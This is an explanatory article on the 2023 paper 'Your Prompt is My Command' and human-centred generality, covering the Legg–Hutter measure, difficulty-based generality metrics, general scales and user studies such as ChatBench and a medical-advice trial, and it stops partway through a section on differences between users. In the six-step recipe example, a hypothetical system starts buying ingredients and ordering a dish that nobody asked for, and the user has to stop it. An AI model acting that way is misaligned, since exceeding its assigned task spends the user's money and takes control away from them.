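# Human-Centred Generality: "Your Prompt is My Command" (Schellaert et al., 2023)

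## The paper and the view of generality it argues against

Human-centred generality (HCG) measures how general an AI system is for a particular person. A system's HCG is higher when that person can get further with a wide range of their own tasks, using the instructions they naturally give, at a cost they find acceptable. *Your Prompt is My Command* (Schellaert, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term. It argues against a longer tradition in AI research that treats generality as a property of the machine and measures it without reference to a user.

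The paper has ten authors, who work on AI, philosophy, psychometrics and language technology at universities in Spain, Canada, Britain and Israel. They submitted it to the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in August 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The journal published it in its AI & Society track in May 2023 (volume 77, pages 377–394), and the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence ran an abstract reprint in March 2024. The paper is conceptual and contains a definition, a formula and a research agenda, but no experiments or ratings of systems.

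"Your Prompt is My Command" argues that an AI model that takes instructions from a person is general only to the extent that it is effective for that person's tasks and usual ways of asking. It adds that tests that leave the person out are informative but cannot establish how general the model is in this sense.

A prompt is whatever a user gives a model as an instruction: text, an image, a sound or some mix of these. The model "continues" the prompt to produce its output. A multimodal model handles more than one of these kinds of material. The paper's examples, now dated, include GPT-3, which turned text into text, DALL-E, which turned written descriptions into pictures, and Flamingo, which took images together with text and answered in text. Schellaert and colleagues grouped such systems, along with some for speech and program code, under the name "massive multimodal models". They noticed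 that failures were hard to explain, unlike those of a calculator, because a bad answer might come from the wording of the prompt, a real limit of the system, or a gap in its training data.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a fixed way of marking the answers. Researchers run a model on the questions and usually report the share it gets right. This is stand-alone evaluation, in which the prompts are also fixed and no user is involved.

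### Generality without a user

Schellaert and colleagues only briefly describe the view they oppose. They write that AI researchers commonly assume a system must be autonomous, and often reduce generality to success in a wide range of tasks. For this they cite a survey of definitions by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter gave the view its most complete mathematical form in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), and it deserves to be considered in that form.

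Legg and Hutter condensed what psychologists had written about human intelligence into a working definition: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that acts, and an environment is anything it acts in, such as a game, a puzzle or a test. The environment responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.

Legg and Hutter considered telling the agent its goal, but decided that this assumed too much skill with language. They remarked that direct explanation does not work very well even on a dog or a cat. Instead, they used a numerical reward that the agent tries to maximise. This was a sensible choice in 2007, but it removed the instruction and the person who gives it from the theory.

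Their measure is a sum over environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), for all μ in E

- π is the agent, understood as a rule that takes everything seen so far and picks the next action. A program qualifies, and so does a human pressing keys.
- μ is one environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
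- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A random string of the same length has no such shortcut.
- Υ(π), the result, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight given to each environment. Every extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth. Because E is infinite, its environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, which is the correct answer on an intelligence test, even though a fourth-degree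 polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, has a very high V for chess. But chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and Deep Blue gets almost no reward in the others. Legg and Hutter conclude that a crude learner, which only keeps a table of what has brought reward before, would score higher overall. That ranking seems right for a measure of generality.

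There is a good case for keeping users out of such a measure. Υ is a single number that does not depend on how other agents perform, so any two systems can be compared on one scale. It also does not depend on a tester's choice of questions. In an ordinary intelligence test, someone chooses and weights the problems, and Legg and Hutter point out that culture and values shape those decisions. A defender of Υ can similarly object that any user-relative measure partly measures the user, since its score can change when the user changes and the machine stays the same.

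Nobody can calculate Υ, because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that this makes a practical test hard to build. Legg and Hutter had already answered this objection by distinguishing a definition from a test. Mathematicians similarly define a random sequence as one with no regularity, although no finite set of tests can confirm that a sequence has none. If they defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed.

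That reply is good, but it doesn't address the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the justification for the formula. If simplicity is not the right reason to count one environment more than another, the weights need another basis. In the HCG formula, they depend on how often a given person needs a task and how that person tends to ask for it. Legg and Hutter admitted that they did not know how a human would score on their scale, and wondered whether some learning algorithms might score higher. That uncertainty is tolerable in a theory of machine intelligence, but it makes the scale less helpful to someone deciding whether a system will be useful to them.

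### What an average leaves out

To measure generality without involving users, researchers average a model's scores over benchmarks. Benchmarks are cheap because no one has to recruit participants. Other laboratories can repeat the tests, and models tested on the same questions get comparable scores. Schellaert and colleagues grant that this kind of testing is informative and "comparatively cheap".

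Very different patterns of success can produce the same average. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo et al., 2021) gives a small example. Two agents attempt six tasks of four items each, and both average 0.625 (15 of 24 items). Agent A gets at least one item right on every task, while agent B fails two tasks completely, so on that evidence agent A looks like the generalist.

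Sorting the items by difficulty instead makes agent B look more general than agent A. Agent B is consistently good on the easy items and drops off sharply on harder ones. Agent A is inconsistent at every level of difficulty, and it gets every item from one subject area wrong, including the easy ones. Agent B failed two tasks because their items were hard, but difficulty doesn't explain agent A's failures in that subject area. The way the test designer happened to group items into tasks had hidden this difference.

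The 2021 paper's remedy is to call an agent general if it succeeds at everything up to some level of difficulty. This separates two quantities that a single average combines. Plotting ψ(h), the agent's success rate on items of difficulty h, gives a curve.

- Capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh. It records how much difficulty the agent can handle.
- The first moment, M, is the same area with each part multiplied by its difficulty: M = ∫ h·ψ(h) dh. It grows when the successes sit further out among the hard items.
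- Spread, S, is √(2M − Ψ²).
- Generality, Γ, is 1/S.

An agent that solves everything up to difficulty Ψ and nothing beyond it has a first moment M of exactly Ψ²/2, so the formula gives it a spread of zero. Any other curve with the same area has more of its success on harder items, which raises M. Spread therefore measures how far an agent's curve is from the ideal step, in the same units as difficulty.

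Take three imaginary systems that face items spaced evenly from difficulty 0 to 10. All three get half of them right.

| Pattern of success | Capability | First moment | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 5, nothing above | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | infinite |
| Half the items at every level | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Nothing up to 5, everything above | 5 | 37.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 |

These systems have the same average score and the same capability, but they differ in generality, which matters to anyone who has to rely on one of them. If a perfectly general system solves a task, it also solves every easier task, so a person who knows how hard a task is can predict whether the system will solve it. In a comparison on 25 letter-series puzzles, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that one human had lower capability than a specialised program but higher generality. But on a different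 test, simple learning algorithms were more general than humans at similar capability.

The 2021 paper allows difficulty to come from the item itself, such as its size or the memory it requires, or from how many other agents fail it. The assessment of generality depends on this choice, because a different difficulty scale gives a different curve. With either method, an item's difficulty is the same regardless of who is asking.

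### General scales

The current form of this approach, presented in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025), tries to supply the missing difficulty scales for language models. The paper first appeared as a preprint, and *Nature* published the final version on 1 April 2026 (Cambridge Judge Business School, *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, 2026). Its senior author, Hernández-Orallo, was also the last-named author of the HCG paper, and three more of the HCG paper's ten authors contributed. They evidently see a use for both approaches.

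The method begins with 18 scales of demand. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and modelling other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual an item is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", with a written description and three sample items for each level. A classic puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 on modelling other minds and 0 on quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with a consensus of five human raters.

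The scales do use people as a yardstick. In the supplement to the *Nature* article, Zhou and colleagues tie each level to the number of people needed for at least one of them to very probably answer correctly. That number grows tenfold with each level.

To profile a model, the researchers take one scale at a time and keep only the items on which no other demand is higher. They plot success against level and fit a falling curve. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time, which they estimate as the area under the curve. This is the same measure as capability in the 2021 paper, now applied to 18 scales. Unlike an average score, which also depends on the choice of test items, ability is meant to describe the model alone. Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural science and averages 62% on the items used to estimate it. Zhou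 and colleagues note that adding many copies of the hardest items would bring the average below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3.

Prediction works by comparing a model's ability profile with an item's demand profile. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and an item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the item demands more than its ability on the second scale. For the actual forecasts, the team trained a small statistical predictor for each of 15 models, using the 18 demand levels and a measure of how hard the item is to guess. They scored the predictors by AUROC, the chance that a predictor rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.

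The demand-based predictors averaged 0.84 on held-out items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks absent from their training, and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A model's average accuracy, the headline number on a leaderboard, scores only 0.5 on this measure because it gives the same forecast for every item. A language model that the team trained to make the same forecasts from the text of the question came closer, reaching 0.79 on new tasks. The demand-based predictors had a clearer lead in calibration, which is how closely the forecast probabilities match actual success rates. Their average error was 0.022, against 0.075 for the language model.

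Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports "~88% accuracy" on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This may be a mistake, because in the preprint GPT-4o's AUROC is 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones.

There are reasons to be careful with the numbers. The strongest models in the preprint, such as OpenAI's o1, are now old, yet they succeeded fairly often at level 5, where the battery already had too few items, so newer models would need harder ones. On new benchmarks, the predictors lost the most accuracy for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The supplement also reports that a predictor does fairly well using only how unusual, long and guessable an item is, so some of the success comes from the format of benchmark questions. Still, other researchers have begun to build on the scales. *Scales++* (2025) uses them to pick smaller test sets.

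This challenges HCG much more strongly than a benchmark average does. It can identify which demand a model fails to meet, and it often predicts the outcome of a task the model has never seen, with no user involved. Zhou and colleagues reasonably regard sound benchmark testing as a prerequisite for assessing AI in interactive use, and they do not offer this method as a replacement for studies with people.

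But the forecast starts from an item that somebody has already written. In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues list sensitivity to prompts among the remaining sources of error, though they add that recent models are less prone to it. Two very similar phrasings of a question would normally get the same demand levels, but a model may answer one correctly and the other wrongly. The 18 scales do not capture this difference, so a user who habitually picks the worse phrasing gets a less capable system than the profile describes.

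## How human-centred generality is defined and calculated

Schellaert and colleagues include the user's phrasing in their measure of generality because they see a prompted model as a cognitive extender, a tool so closely coupled to a person's thinking that researchers can study the two as one system. On this view, testing the model alone covers only part of the system.

### Models as extensions of thinking

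The idea comes from the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998), who argued in *The Extended Mind* that thinking can take place partly outside the head. One of their examples is Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees in the mind takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while selecting and pressing the rotate button takes about 300. Players often press the button to check whether a shape will fit, as well as to place it. Clark and Chalmers count that rotation as part of the player's thinking, because everyone would call it thinking if it happened in the head.

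Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, much as other people consult their memory. Clark and Chalmers conclude that some of Otto's beliefs are in the notebook, mainly because he rarely acts without consulting it, can easily get at its contents, and automatically believes what he reads there.

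Hernández-Orallo and Vold, in *AI Extenders* (2019), applied this to AI. They define a cognitive extender as something external, physical or virtual, that improves a person's thinking while the two are coupled. The benefit disappears if the extender is removed. They write A[E] for a person A extended by a tool E, and they distinguish extending a person from outsourcing a task. For example, sending a whole novel to a translation program is outsourcing. The program is an extender if the person works through the novel with it, leaving it the easy sentences and correcting its mistakes. With a little knowledge of both languages, that person can produce a better translation than either could alone.

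Schellaert and colleagues illustrate the same idea with Alice, who wants to know how many pieces of fruit she has. With a notebook and a calculator, she has to break the problem down herself, whereas with a multimodal model she only needs to take a photo and ask. She still has to express what she wants in a good prompt, and people differ in how well they do that.

In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out a problem with treating chatbots like Otto's notebook. Otto doesn't check his notebook, but a sensible user checks a language model because it can be confidently wrong. They conclude that, strictly speaking, people consult such a model rather than extend their minds with it. They prefer Hernández-Orallo and Vold's definition, which doesn't require automatic belief. That definition also suits HCG better, since HCG counts checking as part of the effort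 of using a model.

But relaxing the conditions makes it harder to say where thinking stops. *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, a defence of the extended mind, discusses the fear of "cognitive bloat", in which almost anything a person interacts with becomes part of their mind. It replies that the coupling must be reliable and lasting. Reliability is the greatest weakness of language models.

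Chalmers raised a different difficulty in a 2024 talk. According to Robophilosophy's *Keynote by David Chalmers*, he argued that social AI systems will "decreasingly extend the mind" as they become more like agents. The example of the translated novel already suggested this, because a system that takes a job and returns the finished result is doing outsourced work.

HCG can withstand this objection because its formula requires only a person who has tasks, asks for them in some way and bears the costs. A person who hands over an entire job still does all of that. However, the argument for treating the person and the model as a single thinking system would be weaker.

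### The definition and the formula

A system has human-centred generality for a user if it works effectively for them on a wide range of their own tasks when they give it their usual commands. If the system can do a task but the user never finds the command for it, that ability doesn't count towards the system's generality for that user.

Schellaert and colleagues turn this into a weighted sum:

V_h(M) = Σ P(t|h) × P(p|t,h,M) × v_h(M,t,p), for all tasks t and prompts p

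- h is a particular person and M is a particular model. (In the 2021 metric, the same letters stood for difficulty and the first moment.)
- P(t|h) is the task distribution: how likely this person is to need task t.
- P(p|t,h,M) is the prompt distribution: how likely this person is to write prompt p when they want task t from model M.
- v_h(M,t,p) is the utility: the benefit to this person of using that prompt for that task, minus the costs.
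- V_h(M), the result, is the utility this person can expect from the model on average.

M has to include every step between the user's words and the output, even steps the user may not know about. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) reports a December 2023 experiment in which some participants were assigned a version of the image generator DALL-E 3 where GPT-4 rewrote their prompts before the image model received them. The participants did not know about the rewriting. A tester who sent prompts straight to the image model would be evaluating a different M from the one these participants used.

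### What goes into the utility

Schellaert and colleagues divide the use of a prompted model into six steps. Their example is a hungry user who wants a recipe video based on what is in her refrigerator.

1. She has a task she wants done, and perhaps some material to go with it.
2. She works out how to ask, using her mental model of the system, which is her own idea of what it can do and how it will respond. She then wraps the task in a prompt, here a photo of the refrigerator and a spoken question.
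3. The system runs and produces an output.
4. She unwraps the output, which means extracting the part she needs, and checks it. This system has made a recipe video, but it has also started buying ingredients and ordering the finished dish from a restaurant, and she has to stop it.
5. She uses the recipe.
6. She updates her mental model. Next time, she will be more explicit about wanting a video.

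A benchmark mostly measures whether the output of step 3 is correct. The other steps take effort too, and a mistake that gets past step 4 can do harm at step 5. The paper lists eight benefits and costs that belong in v_h:

| Item | What it covers | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Service (benefit) | The value of the answer, compared with the cost of doing the task oneself | Task |
| Templating the prompt (cost) | Devising a general form of request and anticipating the format of the result | System |
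| Wrapping and unwrapping (cost) | Inserting the details of one case and extracting the usable answer | System |
| Validation (cost) | Checking that the answer makes sense or is fit for its purpose | Task |
| Incorrect or unsafe results (cost) | The wider consequences of acting on a bad answer, including side effects and harmful stereotypes | Task |
| Miscalibration (cost) | Being misled by the confidence the system expresses | System |
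| User's training (cost) | Building and updating a mental model of the system | System |
| Reusability (benefit) | Spreading the cost of learning and templating over repeated tasks | Task |

"System" marks the items that depend mostly on the system, and "Task" those on which the task also has a large effect.

The list helps to explain why some uses caught on early. DALL-E's pictures of chairs shaped like avocados were hard to make or find otherwise, and anyone could check them at a glance. Schellaert and colleagues contrast this use with working out the price of an item on sale, where they question how useful a model is, and with choosing the dose of a prescribed drug, where they ask how dangerous it is. The drawbacks of using a model can cancel the benefit even when its output is as good as the user's own work, as an experiment with GPT-3 had suggested. The paper doesn't provide a common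 unit for the eight items, so anyone applying the formula has to decide how to weigh, for example, time spent typing against the risk of a wrong dose.

### A worked example

The paper gives no numerical example, so the one below is invented. It measures utility in minutes saved. In it, 70% of a person's requests are for summaries of reports and 30% are for spreadsheet formulas. Each request is either plain, such as a single hurried sentence, or careful, with the context and desired format spelled out. A negative number means using the model takes longer than doing the task by hand.

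| | Summary, plain prompt | Formula, plain prompt | Summary, careful prompt | Formula, careful prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −2 | −4 | 10 | 8 |
| Model B | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Weighting the two tasks gives each model's value for each style of prompt:

- Model A, plain: 0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × (−4) = −2.6
- Model A, careful: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4
- Model B, plain: 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.4
- Model B, careful: 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 = 4.4

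Given the same tasks, a novice might write plain prompts 80% of the time and an expert 10% of the time.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8 × (−2.6) + 0.2 × 9.4 = −0.2 | 0.1 × (−2.6) + 0.9 × 9.4 = 8.2 |
| Model B | 0.8 × 3.4 + 0.2 × 4.4 = 3.6 | 0.1 × 3.4 + 0.9 × 4.4 = 4.3 |

The expert should choose model A and the novice model B. The novice would even be slightly better off with no model than with model A. A benchmark with only careful prompts would rank model A first for everyone, by 9.4 to 4.4, but that ranking is correct only for people who write plain prompts less than about 45% of the time.

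Model A can do more, as the benchmark shows. A novice who learned to prompt like the expert would gain 8.4 minutes per task with model A and only 0.7 with model B. The better choice for a novice therefore also depends on how quickly they will learn, which V_h(M) doesn't account for because it describes them only as they are now.

### Two feedback loops

Developers train models on users' feedback and preferences, while users learn which prompts work. Schellaert and colleagues call this mutual adaptation the cognitive loop. Some users found that adding "Yo be real" to a prompt made GPT-3 indicate when it couldn't answer a question, and others improved a model's arithmetic by telling it to show its work. More drastically, users might switch from their native language to one that the model handles better.

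Later work supports the claim that people adapt. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) cites evidence that users reword their prompts to get better results and use a model less after seeing it make errors. It adds that one early exchange can affect the rest of a conversation. This is hard to capture in a formula with a single p. Schellaert and colleagues also describe people building up a picture with the image model GLIDE, where each output becomes part of the next input. To cover such cases, p would have to represent how the user conducts the whole conversation, including how they react to each answer.

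People may also change when the model doesn't adapt to them. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers had 992 people ask language models for advice every day for five days. Some participants used a model that drew on their earlier conversations or survey answers, and others used one with no personalisation. Several of the changes over time came mainly from repeated exposure, although personalisation affected how people sought advice and shared information. The study was about attitudes and behaviour, so it doesn't show whether people got more of their tasks done.

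Fewer studies cover the whole loop, in which people and AI adapt to each other. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review, counted 7, compared with 12 on people adapting to AI and 8 on AI adapting to people. Almost none of this research measured whether mutual adaptation improves joint results over time, which one would need to know to predict how V_h(M) will change.

In the data loop, models learn from material on the web, people publish what the models produce, and developers collect some of that output to train the next models. Biases in the original material can therefore pass from one generation of models to the next. Schellaert and colleagues also worry about training data that contains test questions, which makes test scores unreliable. They hypothesise that both loops will harm individuals and society if nobody controls them, for instance by perpetuating social inequalities.

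### Problems with the formula

The formula has further problems, most of which Schellaert and colleagues do not discuss. The most serious is that V_h(M) measures expected usefulness and does not reward breadth, although the verbal definition requires "a wide range" of tasks. Suppose one task makes up 91% of a person's needs and nine others make up 1% each. A specialist model worth 10 on the main task and nothing on the rest scores 0.91 × 10 = 9.1. It therefore scores higher than an all-round model worth 8 on all ten tasks, which scores 8.

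This person may hardly ever need the other nine tasks, which is a good reason to buy the specialist, but it would be strange to call the specialist the more general system. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) uses a simpler criterion, under which a system is general if users can ask it to perform many tasks. By that criterion the all-round model is more general, because it performs ten tasks and the specialist performs one.

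Counting tasks also has a weakness, because the total depends on how finely one divides them. The HCG formula is less sensitive to this, since splitting one task into two, each with half the weight and the same utility, leaves the sum unchanged. A reasonable compromise would be to report both V_h(M) and the number of the person's tasks on which the model helps, much as the 2021 metric separates capability from generality.

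The breadth of a person's tasks also enters the formula as a cost. Schellaert and colleagues note under reusability that a person with more varied tasks can reuse fewer prompts, which raises the cost of each one. This cost depends on the person's whole mix of tasks, so it doesn't fit neatly into v_h(M,t,p), which covers one task and one prompt at a time.

Another difficulty is that the task distribution, P(t|h), doesn't depend on the model, although the prompt distribution, P(p|t,h,M), does. The formula therefore treats people's tasks as the same whatever model they have. Yet Schellaert and colleagues write that using a model changes the range of tasks a person considers solvable. Someone who has never drawn may start to want illustrations once a model can make them. A disappointed novice may stop using model A, which the formula can represent only if "no prompt" counts as a prompt with a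 utility of zero.

The obvious fix is to make the probability of each task depend on the model as well as the user, written P(t|h,M), but this makes comparisons between models less fair. In the worked example, model A saves the expert 8.8 minutes per summary and 6.8 per spreadsheet formula. If she started asking for summaries 90% of the time instead of 70%, the model's score for her would rise from 8.2 to 8.6 even though the model had not improved. A developer could therefore raise a model's score by steering people towards the tasks it does best.

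A person's score can also rise because their own skills decline, since the service benefit is relative to the effort of doing the task alone. If a report takes someone 20 minutes alone and 12 with a model, the model saves 8 minutes. If they get out of practice and need 30 minutes alone, it saves 18. Hernández-Orallo and Vold warned about this kind of atrophy, but the evidence for it is mixed. Margondai and colleagues describe a study of 19 experienced endoscopists, who look for growths in the bowel. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, their detection rate without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, but the patients before and after differed in ways that could explain the drop. A meta-analysis of 57 studies, by contrast, linked general use of technology to a lower risk of cognitive impairment in older adults. Neither finding is about prompted models. Testers could avoid the problem by using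 each person's unaided speed, measured before they start using the model, as the baseline.

Companies and governments usually need one figure for many people. Schellaert and colleagues accept that it can make sense to average V_h(M) over a population, or even to use a fixed set of tasks and prompts. They answer the worry about aggregation by noting that the formula makes the chosen population explicit. The choice matters in the worked example. With equal numbers of novices and experts, model A averages 4.0 and model B 3.95, but with nine novices to every expert, model A averages 0.64 and model B 3.67. Benchmark designers make a similar choice about whose tasks and prompts to count, but they rarely state it.

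This is a good answer to whose needs count, but it doesn't settle how to compare a benefit to one person with a benefit to another. Even when benefits are measured in minutes, a minute may be worth more to some people than to others. If a minute is worth twice as much to the novice as to the expert, the near-tie in the evenly mixed group becomes a clear lead for model B, 5.75 to 3.9. Whoever does the averaging has to choose how much weight to give each person's minutes, and should state that choice along with the population.

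## What people achieve with a model, compared with the model's own score

Testers could leave users out with little loss if a model's score on its own predicted what people achieve with it. The two figures could differ, as long as they ranked models in the same order or the difference was a steady amount that testers could subtract. Researchers can check this by giving the same tasks to people alone, to models alone, and to people using models.

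### The experiment with GPT-3

An early experiment of this kind came before the HCG paper and also involved Hernández-Orallo. In 2022, Moreno Casares, Loe and colleagues, in *How General-Purpose Is a Language Model?*, compared what a task costs a person with and without GPT-3. In simplified form, with averages in place of sums over possible prompts and answers, the costs of doing n items of the same task are:

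- Without the model: n × (L + βG)
- With the model: αD + n × (L + γ(W + U) + δV)

L is the loss, which runs from 0 for a fully useful answer to 1 for a useless one. G is the time a person needs to work out an answer unaided. D, W, U and V are the times spent on templating, wrapping, unwrapping and validation. D is outside the brackets because the person does the templating only once. The Greek letters are weights, which are needed because loss and seconds have no common unit.

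Thirty-six volunteers wrote prompts for GPT-3 and later rated its answers, while 34 others did the same tasks unaided and rated their own answers. Each person had three items of each task, so the first group wrote 432 prompts.

| Task | Mean loss with GPT-3 | Mean loss without | Effort with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out a discounted price | 0.61 | 0.31 | Higher |
| Emailing a customer about an investment | 0.59 | 0.38 | Higher |
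| Suggesting a recipe from a list of ingredients | 0.35 | 0.35 | Higher |
| Writing song lyrics for a two-year-old | 0.47 | 0.47 | No clear difference |

The weights don't change the verdict on the first three tasks, because using GPT-3 took more effort and its answers were no better. Someone with hundreds of prices to work out might have saved time with GPT-3, since D would be spread over more items, but the answers would still have been worse. The recipe result is harder to interpret because unaided volunteers just named a dish, whereas GPT-3 often wrote a whole recipe with ingredients that weren't on the list.

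Moreno Casares and colleagues also asked whether GPT-3 failed because it lacked the ability or because it misunderstood the instruction. They reasoned that a model that understands what to do should succeed on very easy items, so they attributed loss on the easiest items to misunderstanding and any further loss on harder items to limited ability. A member of the team scored the answers for this analysis, because volunteers saw little use in even a correct answer to a trivial question. On the discount task, the average loss was 0.71 on the easiest items, which the team interpreted as a gap in understanding, and it rose on harder items.

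That reading is plausible but uncertain, because a high loss on easy items can also mean that the model has no ability at all, as Moreno Casares and colleagues acknowledge. Giving GPT-3 the same sums in a carefully written prompt would help to show which explanation is right. On the other three tasks, loss showed no clear trend with difficulty, so the method could not distinguish between the explanations there either.

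GPT-3 is now only of historical interest, and the team expected the results to change as models improved and users adapted. They also did not directly compare their results with a benchmark score on the same items.

### The same questions with and without users

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) compared models' own scores with what people achieved using them. They tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model from Meta, on 396 mathematics, physics and moral reasoning questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. They also paid people to answer the questions with a chatbot's help, and collected 7,336 conversations. Participants wrote their own prompts. Some used the chatbot straight away, while others first tried each question alone.

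In the usual test format, a model sees the whole question and must reply with a single letter. Scores from this format differed from users' accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. When Chang and colleagues let the model reply freely and used GPT-4o to pick out its answer, the average difference fell to 10 points. So about half of the error came from requiring a single-letter reply, which testers can correct without recruiting anyone.

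The remaining error affects the choice of model. When the models answered alone in free text, GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama-3.1-8b. When people used them, its lead shrank to 9 points among those who went straight to the chatbot and 5 among those who had tried the question first. A company that relied on the stand-alone scores would overestimate the benefit of paying for the larger model.

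The scores were also poor at predicting which questions users would get right. Across questions, the correlation between the model's accuracy and its users' accuracy was about 0.45. If the two had measured the same thing, sampling noise alone would have lowered the correlation only to between 0.88 and 0.94. Adding people's unaided accuracy to the prediction raised the correlation only to 0.55 for one group of users and 0.63 for the other.

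Benchmarks test a model as if a user passes on the question almost word for word, gets an answer and submits it. Only 34% of the conversations went that way. Chang and colleagues examined conversations in which users got a question wrong that GPT-4o always got right on its own. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these, so users ignoring good advice was the less common problem. In the rest, it gave a wrong answer or none, often because the user had asked a slightly different question or left out something essential.

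Users working with Llama-3.1-8b were more accurate than the model alone on 44% of questions and less accurate on 39%. With GPT-4o, they were more accurate on 15% and less accurate on 57%. Because the direction of the difference varies by question and model, subtracting a fixed amount from a benchmark score would not give the accuracy people achieve with the model.

ChatBench tests only part of what HCG describes. The researchers chose the questions, so the results don't reflect people's own task distributions, and accuracy doesn't measure the user's effort. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (2026), which analyses four collaborative tasks, reports that interactions with identical quality ratings can require very different amounts of effort from the user.

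### Errors that users don't expect or notice

People also have to judge which tasks to give a model and which answers to trust. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues studied this in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), using 32 models that ranged from early versions of GPT-3 to GPT-4. They gave the models five sets of tasks, including addition, anagrams and science questions, with every item in 15 natural wordings. They also asked people how hard the items looked and whether the models' answers were correct.

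The models did worse on items that people expected to be hard, so users could partly predict where a model would fail. But there was almost no level of difficulty at which users could safely stop checking the answers. A model might add very long numbers correctly but fail at "Add 3913 and 92", then succeed when the user typed the same sum with a plus sign. Later models were less sensitive to wording, though the improvement varied with difficulty. They were also more likely to give a plausible wrong answer where earlier models had given no usable answer, and people in the survey often accepted wrong answers as correct.

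These models are old now. According to Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* (2024), the researchers saw the same problems in OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also date from 2024. In the HCG formula, unpredictable errors raise the cost of validation if users check everything, or the cost of incorrect results if they don't.

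### Medical advice for the public

A randomised trial of medical advice shows how much can go wrong when people use a capable model. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of everyday medical problems. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a model that searches the web before answering. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

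When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with participants, they did so about 69% of the time, a drop of roughly 26 points. Fewer than 34.5% of participants with a model named a relevant condition in their own answers, a further drop of at least 34 points.

The transcripts help to explain both losses. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out some of the necessary information. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were not much better than chance at choosing among them. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, and the model told one to seek emergency care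 and the other to lie down in a dark room.

People using the models did worse at naming a relevant condition than the control group, who used whatever they would have used otherwise and had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. On what to do next, the models alone were right 56.3% of the time, while people using them were right less than 44.2% of the time and did no better than the control group. The models' scores on examination questions were a poor guide to how well people would do with them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about the relevant conditions while its users scored below 20%.

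Participants in the trial were not ill. People with real symptoms might describe them more fully, or might be too frightened to, so the gap could differ in practice. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, using ordinary chatbots of that time.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a 2025 trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, where 103 clinical officers treated patients with or without a language model's help. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the unassisted group, which was not a significant difference. Because failure was so rare, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The trial also did not measure how well the model would have done alone.

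### Differences between users

In the GPT-3 experiment, volunteers with better English and more experience of language models tended to get better results. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found a much clearer difference. People played customers with requests such as returning an order, and GPT-4o acted as the shop's agent, which could look up and change the shop's records.

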